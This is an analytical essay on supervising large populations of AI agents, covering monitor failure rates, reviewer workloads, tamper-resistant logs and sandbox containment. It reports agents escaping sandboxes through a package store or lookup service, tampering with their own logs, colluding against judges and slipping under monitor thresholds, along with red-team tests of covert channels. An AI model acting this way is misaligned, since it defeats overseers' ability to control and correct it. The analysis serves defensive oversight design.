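The success rates in the table are extrapolated from fitted lines, and the results of the actual games were sometimes more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, even the best attackers did not win much more than half of their games against the weakest inspectors. More capable attackers were better at producing a working fault but no better at hiding it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. They were also instructed to misbehave, so they were acting out an escape rather than attempting a real one. Debate also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other. If they cooperated to mislead the judge, the method could fail completely.

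Real monitors may also have better evidence than the Guards. The inspectors in Backdoor Code received a finished program with its comments removed, whereas a company can read an agent's reasoning and every earlier draft. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how well real monitoring would work. The comparison of slopes should be more reliable, and it suggests that companies should prefer forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the agent.

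Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if a company has to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight fails with probability p and one failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this chance falls to one half after 69 rounds, which is less than six years at one round a month.

### Why several monitors may be little better than one

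A company can try to make up for imperfect monitors by using several. If k monitors each miss a dangerous action with probability m, and their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is mᵏ. Three such monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.1%.

Now suppose that some common cause defeats all the monitors at once with probability c, and that otherwise they still fail independently. The joint miss rate becomes

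c + (1 − c)mᵏ

With c = 0.05, the miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Out of 10,000 dangerous actions, the monitors would miss about 510, compared with 10 if c were 0. Adding seven more monitors of the same sort would reduce the rate only to 5.0%, whereas halving c would reduce it to 2.6%.

As with agents, testing each monitor separately does not reveal the flaws they share. A company has to give every monitor the same planted cases and count the cases that they all miss.

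Monitors can easily share a cause of failure. Those built on the same model may share its blind spots, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents may share the agents' blind spots. This could have happened in Anthropic's search, where Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts. Text written to mislead one monitor may mislead others. All of them fail if they rely on an incomplete log. In July, the chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the tests, so c was effectively 1 for those monitors.

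The alert that finally led OpenAI to act in July came from a conventional security tool. The tool used different evidence from the monitors that read reasoning, so it did not depend on anyone switching them on. OpenAI now calls for overlapping and independent controls, including extra ones to protect the controls themselves from attack. Tomašev and colleagues also say that their layered defences depend on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated.

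Large groups of agents can help the overseer if the monitor's failures to detect them are independent. If each of ten cooperating agents has a 50% chance of escaping notice, all ten will escape only about one time in a thousand, and finding one can lead staff to the rest. This advantage disappears if the monitor has a blind spot that covers all ten.

### Thresholds that agents can learn

Many monitors raise an alert when a measurement passes a fixed limit. If a market flags any agent that sends more than 1,000 messages an hour, an owner who knows the rule can stop at 999 or divide the messages among several agents. Agents can also come to avoid alerts without anyone planning it. If a company shuts down the agents its monitor flags and copies the ones that do well, the remaining agents will tend to be those that stay under the limit, whatever else they do.

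Limits that adjust themselves have a different weakness. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one may not flag growth of 5% a week, which compounds to a nearly 13-fold increase in a year. Monitors therefore need absolute limits as well as relative ones.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the details of monitoring secret from all agents in a market. Secrecy delays agents in adapting to the monitoring, but they can still learn from which actions draw a response. It also makes it harder for honest participants to contest a mistake and for outsiders to judge whether the monitoring works. Random checks don't have to be secret. Suppose an owner splits one suspicious transfer into 20 small ones to stay under a size limit. If the market examines 5% of all transactions at random, it has a 64% chance of examining at least one of the 20.

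### Logs that agents cannot rewrite

Every monitor depends on its records. Some of the July agents tried to tamper with their own records, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and scoring programs use. If the agents had been able to change those logs, the later investigations might have had much less evidence.

Tomašev and colleagues propose logs to which software can add entries but from which it cannot remove any. Each entry carries a short code, called a hash, computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

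hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing an entry in a hash-chained log changes its hash and every hash that follows. An agent with full access to the log could recompute all of these, so someone has to keep a recent hash where the agent cannot reach it. If the agent then alters an earlier entry, the recomputed hash will not match the saved one.

Hashes also can't show whether an entry was true or complete when the system recorded it. The recording software therefore has to run outside the agent's environment and capture each tool call as it passes through. An agent's reasoning may still be dishonest even if the software records it exactly. Agents should not be able to read the monitor's alerts, since these would show them what it detects.

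### No one sees the whole market

In a market, each company has only its own logs. If 1,200 agents are split equally among four companies, each company can observe at most the 44% of possible links between agents that involve one of its own. If they are split equally among 20 companies, each can observe less than 10%.

Outside evaluators usually depend on what each company shows them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it assessed agents that these companies used internally rather than monitoring agents as they trade across a market.

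Tomašev and colleagues suggest shared information hubs where companies could report incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to vetted people and approved monitoring systems. Even a narrow exchange could help, since companies could automatically compare stolen credentials and suspicious internet addresses, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did in July, without handing over whole logs. Detecting collusion or a spreading error would require sharing much more data, including prices, messages and records of who hired whom. Companies have commercial and privacy reasons to withhold this data, and sharing current prices among competitors may make collusion easier. A hub would also be a valuable target for attackers, who could learn what every participant's monitors had detected.

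## How much human reviewers can supervise

When a monitor raises an alert, a person usually has to find out what the agent was doing, decide whether it was dangerous and step in if it was. This takes time, and a company can add agents much faster than it can train people to review them. The number of agents people can supervise depends partly on the kind of review they do and how often it finds no problem.

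### What each kind of review demands

People can review an agent's work before it starts, when it attempts a risky action, while it runs, or after it finishes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give coding agents ordinary research tasks and examine how the agents carry them out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Both studies describe a few people's habits closely, but neither can show how common those habits are.

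Steering happens before the agent starts. The user sets limits, such as files the agent may not delete, agrees on a plan with it, or splits a large job into small ones. To do this well, the user has to foresee what could go wrong. The biologists argued about how much of the method to put in their instructions. Short instructions left the agent to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, while long ones could give away so much of the solution that success meant little. A company with thousands of agents can steer them all with one set of instructions, but a mistake in those instructions also reaches every agent.

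In the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, a reviewer approves actions one at a time, often without knowing where each one leads. Watching an agent live is harder still because the reviewer has to keep up with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely did this. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning and relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Some who caught a mistake midway could not correct the agent, so they stopped it and started again. These developers mostly assigned small, quick tasks, which made it safer to leave agents unwatched than it would be with agents that work for hours.

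A well-chosen cue can make problems easier to spot. The biology team's lead researcher checked one analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, an easy mistake when data passes between two programming languages and one starts counting at zero and the other at one.

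Auditing happens after the agent has finished, so the reviewer has more time but must reconstruct events from records that can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. To produce the two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

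Checking only the final answer is faster but can miss a bad method. The biologists asked an agent to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly was close to average, so the result fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

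Passi and Singh criticise companies that build agents for concentrating on ways to intervene and neglecting what people need to know and see before they intervene. A pause button is easy to add, but it is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Such users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

### The arithmetic of alerts

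Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, and each takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a live database. If one action in a million is dangerous, the company has to find 20 dangerous actions among 20 million each day. Without a monitor, the company would need about 208,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on every action, or about two reviewers for every agent.

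Now suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If N is the number of actions, p the share that is dangerous, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of alerts is

A = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Each day's alerts include 19.8 real cases and about 20,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours a day, the work of about 208 people on eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer works five days a week, the company needs nearly 300.

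Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real, even though the monitor wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless actions. Each reviewer would handle about 96 alerts a day and see a real one roughly every ten working days.

The company can reduce this workload in several ways, which differ in how many dangerous actions still reach a person.

| Arrangement | Cases for people per day | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewers, approximately |
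|---|---|---|---|
| People review every action | 20,000,000 | 20 | 208,000 |
| People review every alert | 20,020 | 19.8 | 208 |
| People review a random 5% of alerts | 1,001 | 1 | 10 |
| People review alerts only for the riskiest 5% of actions | 1,016 | 15.8 | 11 |
| The monitor raises a tenth as many false alarms | 2,020 | 19.8 | 21 |

Random sampling saves the most labour but misses 19 of the 20 dangerous actions. It is much better at detecting common faults. If 1% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty action.

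Sorting actions into risk tiers works better if most of the danger comes from a small share of actions. The table assumes that 5% of actions, such as large payments and changes to permissions, include 80% of the dangerous ones. The top tier may be small in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But tiers fail when danger builds up from routine steps. OpenAI's agents created their message board by leaving files in a package store, an action that few companies would have put in the top tier.

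Reducing false alarms is the most attractive option because it would not make the monitor miss more dangerous actions. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the workload and would find one additional dangerous action every five or six days. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in a million harmless actions.

Real monitors can perform much worse than this. Anthropic built a classifier that decides whether Claude Code may take an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the final miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

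With a monitor like that, the company in the example would need more than 800 reviewers. Anthropic avoids the problem by sending most refusals back to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. False alarms therefore take up little of reviewers' time, but a person may never see an isolated refusal that was a real warning.

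Daily averages also don't show sudden peaks in alerts. With all 208 reviewers on shift, the company can clear about 2,500 alerts an hour. If a faulty update made one agent in ten raise an alert at the same moment, the last of those 10,000 alerts would wait about four hours.

Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files from the July attack at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or 73 working days. Ten or eleven people could have read them over the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could easily have afforded that. Understanding the messages would have taken longer, and the agents' full records were far larger. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read. Many of the roughly 1,200 agents' transcripts were several times that length.

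### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a dangerous action will recognise it. Two well-known weaknesses make this doubtful: approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when a request seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks.

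Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

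Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers had nothing at stake in the practice environment and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default. Neither point seems enough to explain a failure rate of 86%. If the 208 reviewers in the example did no better, they would recognise fewer than three of the 20 dangerous actions each day. They should do somewhat better because they know a monitor has flagged every case they see, but they also know nearly all of these cases are harmless.

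Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's February measurements showed that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

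That may be right, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, not how much they missed. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were also less involved in harder work. In Anthropic's customer data, they had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

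Spending more effort on review does not guarantee success either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

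Laziness doesn't explain most of these failures, since participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. They tested something specific to the task in only 40. That test revealed the fault in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They found the other two faults without a targeted test. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came from not knowing what to test. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

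Programming knowledge seemed to help. Participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The tasks differed from reviewing an alert, but these times suggest that five minutes per case may be optimistic. At ten minutes per case, the company in the example would need twice as many reviewers.

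A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous program had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer who sees one real case every two weeks will be less alert almost all of the time.

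Dhanorkar and colleagues found similar weaknesses among professionals. Developers often treated passing tests as proof that a program was correct, and assumed that an agent had followed the plan it had shown them. They also deferred to agents on subjects they knew little about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Such shortcuts are often reasonable ways to save time, but they make reviewers depend most on the agent when they are least able to correct its mistakes.

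### How many agents can one person follow?

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that large swarms should be outlawed because humans can supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport gives no measurements to back this number, but it has some support from the fact that the number of possible links between agents grows rapidly as agents are added.

Surveys suggest that supervising agents is tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Those whose jobs demanded a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder. Workers felt most productive with three AI tools at once, and less so with more than four. But the survey measured how people felt rather than how many mistakes they caught, and the number of tools a worker uses is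 not the number of agents they can supervise.

Robotics research suggests the opposite. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises at US Army training sites. One person could supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload, according to Oregon State University, where Adams works. But a manageable workload does not show that the supervisor would notice every error. A robot in the wrong place may also be easier to spot than an AI agent that opens a file for the wrong reason.

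These findings are compatible if the limit depends on how often each agent needs attention. If every agent needs five minutes an hour, one person can supervise at most 12, and fewer if several need help at once. If every agent needs five minutes in an eight-hour day, the maximum is 96. A fixed limit of ten agents per person would be too low for some work and too high for other work, such as hacking tests in which even one agent may need constant attention.

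Davenport's ban would also have drawbacks. For 100,000 agents, it would require at least 10,000 supervisors, compared with 208 people to review alerts. He acknowledges that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, though the company could not rule out that the agents had used a researcher's private data. The ban would also need to define a swarm carefully, because OpenAI meant the July agents to work alone and a rule that covered only deliberate teams would have missed them.

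### Keeping the important decisions

People could also stop trying to follow every agent and make only the most important decisions themselves. In a 2024 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several co-authors doubted that organisations would be able to do this, warning that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions".

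The journalist Timothy B. Lee responded in mid-2025 with *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. He had found Claude Code's permission requests annoying and often hard to understand, and soon gave blanket approval for many common commands. But he thinks organisations can let agents do routine work within strict limits and still require human approval for major proposals. A company about to spend months building a factory loses little by spending another week on the plans. Banks and hospitals already accept slow reviews because a serious mistake would do more harm than the delay.

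Users' behaviour gives his proposal some support. They reject plans far more often than individual commands. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. However, 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

Reserving strategic decisions for people is less useful if the agent departs from the plan they approved, as the biologists' agent did with its single fly. Routine choices can also add up to a strategic one. If 1,000 purchasing agents each place small orders with whichever supplier is cheapest that day, a company could become dependent on one supplier without anyone deciding that it should. One reader of Timothy B. Lee's article warned that a very capable AI might persuade people to approve its plans. Lee's examples also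 fit factories and medicine better than trading, where a week's delay would defeat the purpose.

Bengio and Hinton's prediction is already coming true for routine approvals. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing step-by-step approval with its classifier as the default for individual users and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users at business customers that adopted this mode completed about 25% more code changes, so competitors have a reason to follow. But Anthropic's own experiment suggests that step-by-step approval was giving little protection. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is the division of labour that Timothy B. Lee proposed.

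Competition discourages human review more when the review is expensive. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the nearly 300 people who handle alerts in the worked example cost about $290 a year for each agent. One supervisor for every ten agents would cost $10,000 per agent, before adding night shifts. Reviewing alerts would also cause little delay, since each agent would set off a false alarm only about once every five days. Few companies would lose a market over such costs and delays, except where being a few minutes slower means losing the business.

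## Containment and restricted agent markets

Monitors and reviewers will miss some dangerous actions. Containment limits what an agent can reach, which reduces the harm it can do before anyone notices. An agent with a $200 spending limit can't lose $10,000, whether its model misunderstood the task or someone tricked it, so containment helps even when nobody knows why an agent misbehaved. But ten thousand such agents can lose $2 million together, so the population also needs limits of its own.

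### Isolating one agent

Companies often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computer that may be only software on a larger machine. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the sandbox OpenAI now uses for its most advanced models. A container gives the agent's code access only to the files and programs its task requires. The container runs inside a small virtual machine with its own operating system, so code that breaks out of the container still does not control the physical server. Firewalls around the server restrict its network connections, and access rules determine which other services it may use.

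Inside the sandbox, the agent should have only the permissions it needs to do its job. An agent fixing a billing program might receive a copy of the program, a test database of invented customers and an access key that expires after an hour. It couldn't delete real customers' records even if it tried. But someone has to grant new permissions whenever the task changes, and busy staff may grant too many at the start to avoid interruptions.

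Cutting an agent off from the open internet stops it from sending stolen data out and keeps malicious web pages from reaching it. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents fetch outside data only through approved gateways. They also cite CaMeL, a system that enforces rules about where data may go. Even if a malicious web page takes over the model, the software around it should block it from sending a customer list to an address the rules don't allow.

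The July agents also ran on isolated computers, but OpenAI had connected its package store to the internet to download software, and the agents made the store send requests on their behalf. An agent's reach therefore includes whatever it can get other software to do. An audit of only the agent's own permissions will underestimate that reach.

### Compartments, gateways and caps

A company can also divide its agents into compartments. Agents communicate freely within their own compartment but reach other compartments only through a gateway that checks what passes through. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose separating agents that run code from agents that retrieve data, and routing any request between the two groups through a slow, monitored gateway.

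Splitting 1,200 agents into 24 compartments of 50 reduces the number of possible direct links from 719,400 to 29,400, plus up to 276 gateways between pairs of compartments. This makes monitoring much easier, but a harmful message can still spread if there are many imperfect gateways. If each gateway independently catches 95% of harmful messages and agents in one compartment send such a message through all 23 of their gateways, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69%. With only three gateways, the chance is 14%. Each compartment should therefore connect to as few others as the work allows, though a folder shared between compartments would still let agents bypass the gateways.

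A cap on how many agents each agent may create can still allow a large population. If the cap is five, a single agent can grow into a group of 19,531 within six generations. A limit of three generations would stop the group at 156, unless an agent in the last generation could ask an outside agent to start a new count. A shared computing budget is harder to get around. If an agent with 100 hours of computing time gives 30 to a new agent, it keeps 70, and the total stays at 100 however often the agents divide it. This works only if agents can't buy or steal computing time elsewhere.

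Tomašev and colleagues propose adding limits that take effect when agents behave unusually. If an agent created others too quickly, or a group of agents took too much of the available computing power, the market would quarantine the agents involved and impose strict quotas on them.

### Origin and permeability

A sandbox economy applies these ideas to a whole market. Tomašev and colleagues proposed the concept in September 2025 and described such economies along two dimensions, origin and permeability. People may build the economy intentionally, or it may arise spontaneously as more agents begin to trade. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the economy can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

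A laboratory that lets agents trade with play money has built an intentional and nearly impermeable economy. A platform where agents trade freely but can withdraw dollars only through a supervised exchange is intentional and partly permeable. If agents start buying and selling through existing shops and banks, the resulting economy is spontaneous and fully permeable, and isn't really a sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this last outcome unless people change course. They also think the right degree of separation will vary by sector, and that agents for high-risk work may have to pass tests in a sealed environment first.

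No single company can decide how permeable the economy is. Suppose 50 firms agree to keep their agents inside it, and each has a 2% chance per year of connecting an agent to the outside anyway, deliberately or by mistake. The chance that at least one firm does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Every firm benefits from the others' restraint but may profit from connecting its own agents to the outside.

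A separate currency for agents could partly insulate the wider economy from a crash in a sandboxed agent market. If the exchange converted at most $1 million worth of the currency into dollars each day, owners of $50 million worth would need at least 50 days to withdraw it all, which would give regulators time to respond. But a company that had borrowed against its agents' savings could go bankrupt before it withdrew anything. Separation also protects people less as more of the economy moves into the sandbox. If most shops ordered their stock through it, a failure there would soon leave their shelves empty.

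### Four layers of defence

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues developed the idea into a plan for preventing harm from groups of agents, including a patchwork AGI. They assume no single safeguard will be enough, and combine many in four layers.

Market design sets the rules under which agents interact. It includes the barriers described above, verified identities, reputation records, tamper-resistant logs, circuit breakers, taxes and bonds. Agents would also register for specific roles, such as "data analyst", and the market's software would give each agent only the tools and information for its role.

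Baseline agent safety sets the requirements every agent must meet before it may enter the market. The agent has to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, and leave a record that people can audit. It also runs in its own sandbox inside the larger one. Its certificate would expire unless the agent passed new tests, since both agents and attacks change.

Monitoring and oversight would be used to find problems that the rules failed to prevent. The plan includes automated monitors and several independent bodies of trained people with the authority to investigate and intervene. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones, and forensic software would reconstruct how a failure spread.

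Market regulation would include liability, safety standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents may accumulate. International agreements would be meant to keep dangerous agents from moving to countries with weaker rules.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system. Overseers of a single system have to understand an opaque process inside a model. In a market, much of the work passes between agents as messages and payments, which overseers can record, slow down or forbid. If one agent writes a program and another tests it, a monitor can inspect the program as it passes between them.

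This is an advantage, but probably a smaller one than the comparison suggests. A single system also acts through tools, which its owner can log and restrict. The internal workings of agents in a market are still opaque, and some harmful patterns involve no suspicious messages, as Lee's experiments with silent price coordination showed. The argument is strongest if each agent has limited abilities and must use the market to do anything difficult, and much weaker if every agent could do the whole job alone.

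### A purchase that ends in a real payment

Suppose a retailer's agent needs a product manual translated into Portuguese. It hires another company's agent for $180 inside a partly permeable market, and the translation company wants the money in its bank account. Tomašev and colleagues describe the kinds of gates such a purchase might pass through but don't estimate how long they would take, so the delays in the table are assumptions.

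| Gate | What it checks | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's own sandbox | The purchase fits the agent's task and budget | 0.01 seconds |
| Market directory | Both agents have verified owners, valid safety certificates and suitable roles | 0.1 seconds |
| Gateway to the translators' compartment | The manual contains no private data or malicious instructions | 5 seconds |
| Automated contract | Both sides have accepted the price, deadline and limits on using the data | 0.1 seconds |
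| AI judge | The translation is complete and meets the contract | 30 seconds |
| Gateway back to the retailer | The translation contains no malicious instructions | 5 seconds |
| Exit to the banking system | A person confirms the payee, amount and purpose | 15 minutes |

Excluding the time spent translating, the automated gates take about 40 seconds, and waiting for a person accounts for roughly 96% of the delay. Agents could therefore trade quickly inside the market and slow down only when they affected the outside world. If the translating agent hired a proofreading agent and paid it in the market's own currency, the purchase would not need a person.

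Human approval at the exit gate soon becomes a bottleneck. If 100,000 agents each made one such purchase a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the market would need about 1,040 reviewers. The market could combine a company's purchases into one daily payment, but the reviewer would then approve a total without seeing the hundreds of decisions behind it. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human approval will be enough, because a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

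The AI judge is another weak point because someone could try to manipulate it. The market needs a model in this role because an ordinary automated contract can check whether a file arrived on time but can't assess whether a translation is good. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide and test such judges. The judge should also run on a different model from the translating agent, or it may overlook the same errors.

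### Useful channels are also leaks

A completely sealed agent market would be safe for outsiders but useless to them. Every channel through which a market affects the world could also let harm out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Even a market that produced only written reports would have such a channel, because people would act on the reports, and any report long enough to be useful could contain a hidden message or a persuasive mistake.

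Designers usually lose something when they make a channel narrower. A purchasing agent that can pay only ten approved suppliers is much safer than one that can pay anyone, but it can't take advantage of an eleventh supplier's lower price. That trade may suit a hospital buying medicines but not a shopper looking for the cheapest shoes. How permeable a market should be depends on its use, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want people to test different designs on narrow uses first.

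Agents outside the sandbox may also drive out those inside, because safety checks take time and computing power, and a competitor that skipped them could charge less. The best available figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The share in a market could be quite different.

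Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. This should work where buyers bear the risk. A retailer might well pay extra for an agent that won't leak its customer list, but it has less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from cascading power grid failures, and harms of that kind matter most here. Unless the law, banks or suppliers require it, the market would probably provide too little of this protection.

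The four layers also need to fail independently, for the same reason that several monitors do. If each layer independently lets through 10% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if whatever defeats one layer also weakens the next, the first might let through 10% and each of the others half of what reaches it, in which case one in 80 gets past all four.

The plan's safeguards seem bound to share some points of failure, because the market's rules, its monitors and any later court case would all rely on the same directory of agents and the same records of what they did. Anyone who took control of both could weaken several safeguards at once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might take control of them. Regulation works largely through deterrence and compensation, so it adds little protection once an irreversible harm is under way.

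### Why perfect containment is impossible

Tomašev and colleagues concede that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable, and cite a mathematical result from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). That paper considers a checker that could always determine correctly, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. A company with such a checker could run only safe programs.

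To see why this checker can't exist, suppose that it does, and call it Harm. Take any program T and any input x. Now write a new program Q that simulates T running on x, in such a way that T can't affect anything outside the simulation. If T ever finishes, Q then does something harmful. Q is harmful only in that case, so

Harm(Q) = "yes" if and only if T eventually stops on input x

The checker would therefore reveal, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all cases. The problem is "undecidable", so a faster computer or a more intelligent checker would not help.

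The proof rules out a checker that is always right about every possible program, but it doesn't show that every real agent will escape. A company can use a cautious checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and run only the programs that the checker clears. This never lets a harmful program through, but it rejects some harmless ones. Time limits also help. Running a program in isolation for an hour shows whether it stops within that hour, even though no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

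Most practical containment works without predicting harm. A working firewall blocks a forbidden connection regardless of what the program would have done with it. In practice, the danger is that the firewall contains a mistake, which is an engineering problem unrelated to undecidability.

The result is more relevant to the gates that let useful things out. A gate can reliably enforce a $200 limit or a list of approved suppliers, but it can't reliably determine whether an arbitrary program an agent has written will do harm after it leaves the sandbox. This is a good reason to base containment on simple rules that software can enforce, and to give agents narrow jobs for which such rules are enough.

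### What the laboratories changed in late 2026

Nobody has built a sandbox economy at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development. The best evidence about containing advanced agents comes from AI laboratories. They have an easier task than a market operator would, because each laboratory owns all the agents it trains.

After the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights. It also redesigned its network so that breaking into one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. On 18 August, a significant number of runs with its then-unreleased Astra model were still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged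 that the work had caused great cost and delay.

These changes did not prevent another escape. In September, an internal OpenAI model was trying to identify a person from biographical clues when it found that a service for looking up web addresses could still reach the internet. According to 虎嗅网, the model used this route to question an outside chatbot, although nobody had asked it to test the network. It asked for the capital of France and passed on the clues, but never identified the person. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which appears to cover the same escape, reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

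In October OpenAI announced a stricter approach in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had saved and indexed a large collection of real web pages, and its most advanced models now practise searching and browsing on these copies during reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI says the system still needs some outside connections to collect measurements, store logs and manage logins.

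OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. In some tests it gave them full control of a server in a copy of the system, along with source code and documentation, to see whether the outer barriers would hold after the inner ones failed. One agent reached the internet through a connection that the firewall allowed. In a separate experiment, two agents on different virtual machines exchanged messages through the hardware they shared, though the testers had usually given them hints. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and now monitors these routes.

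Helping the agents was reasonable in a test of the outer barriers, because such a test measures how likely those barriers are to fail once the inner ones have failed. A layered defence depends on that likelihood being low. Some readers complained that the agents had received so much help that their success was no surprise. The tests don't show how often an agent would get past the inner barriers without help.

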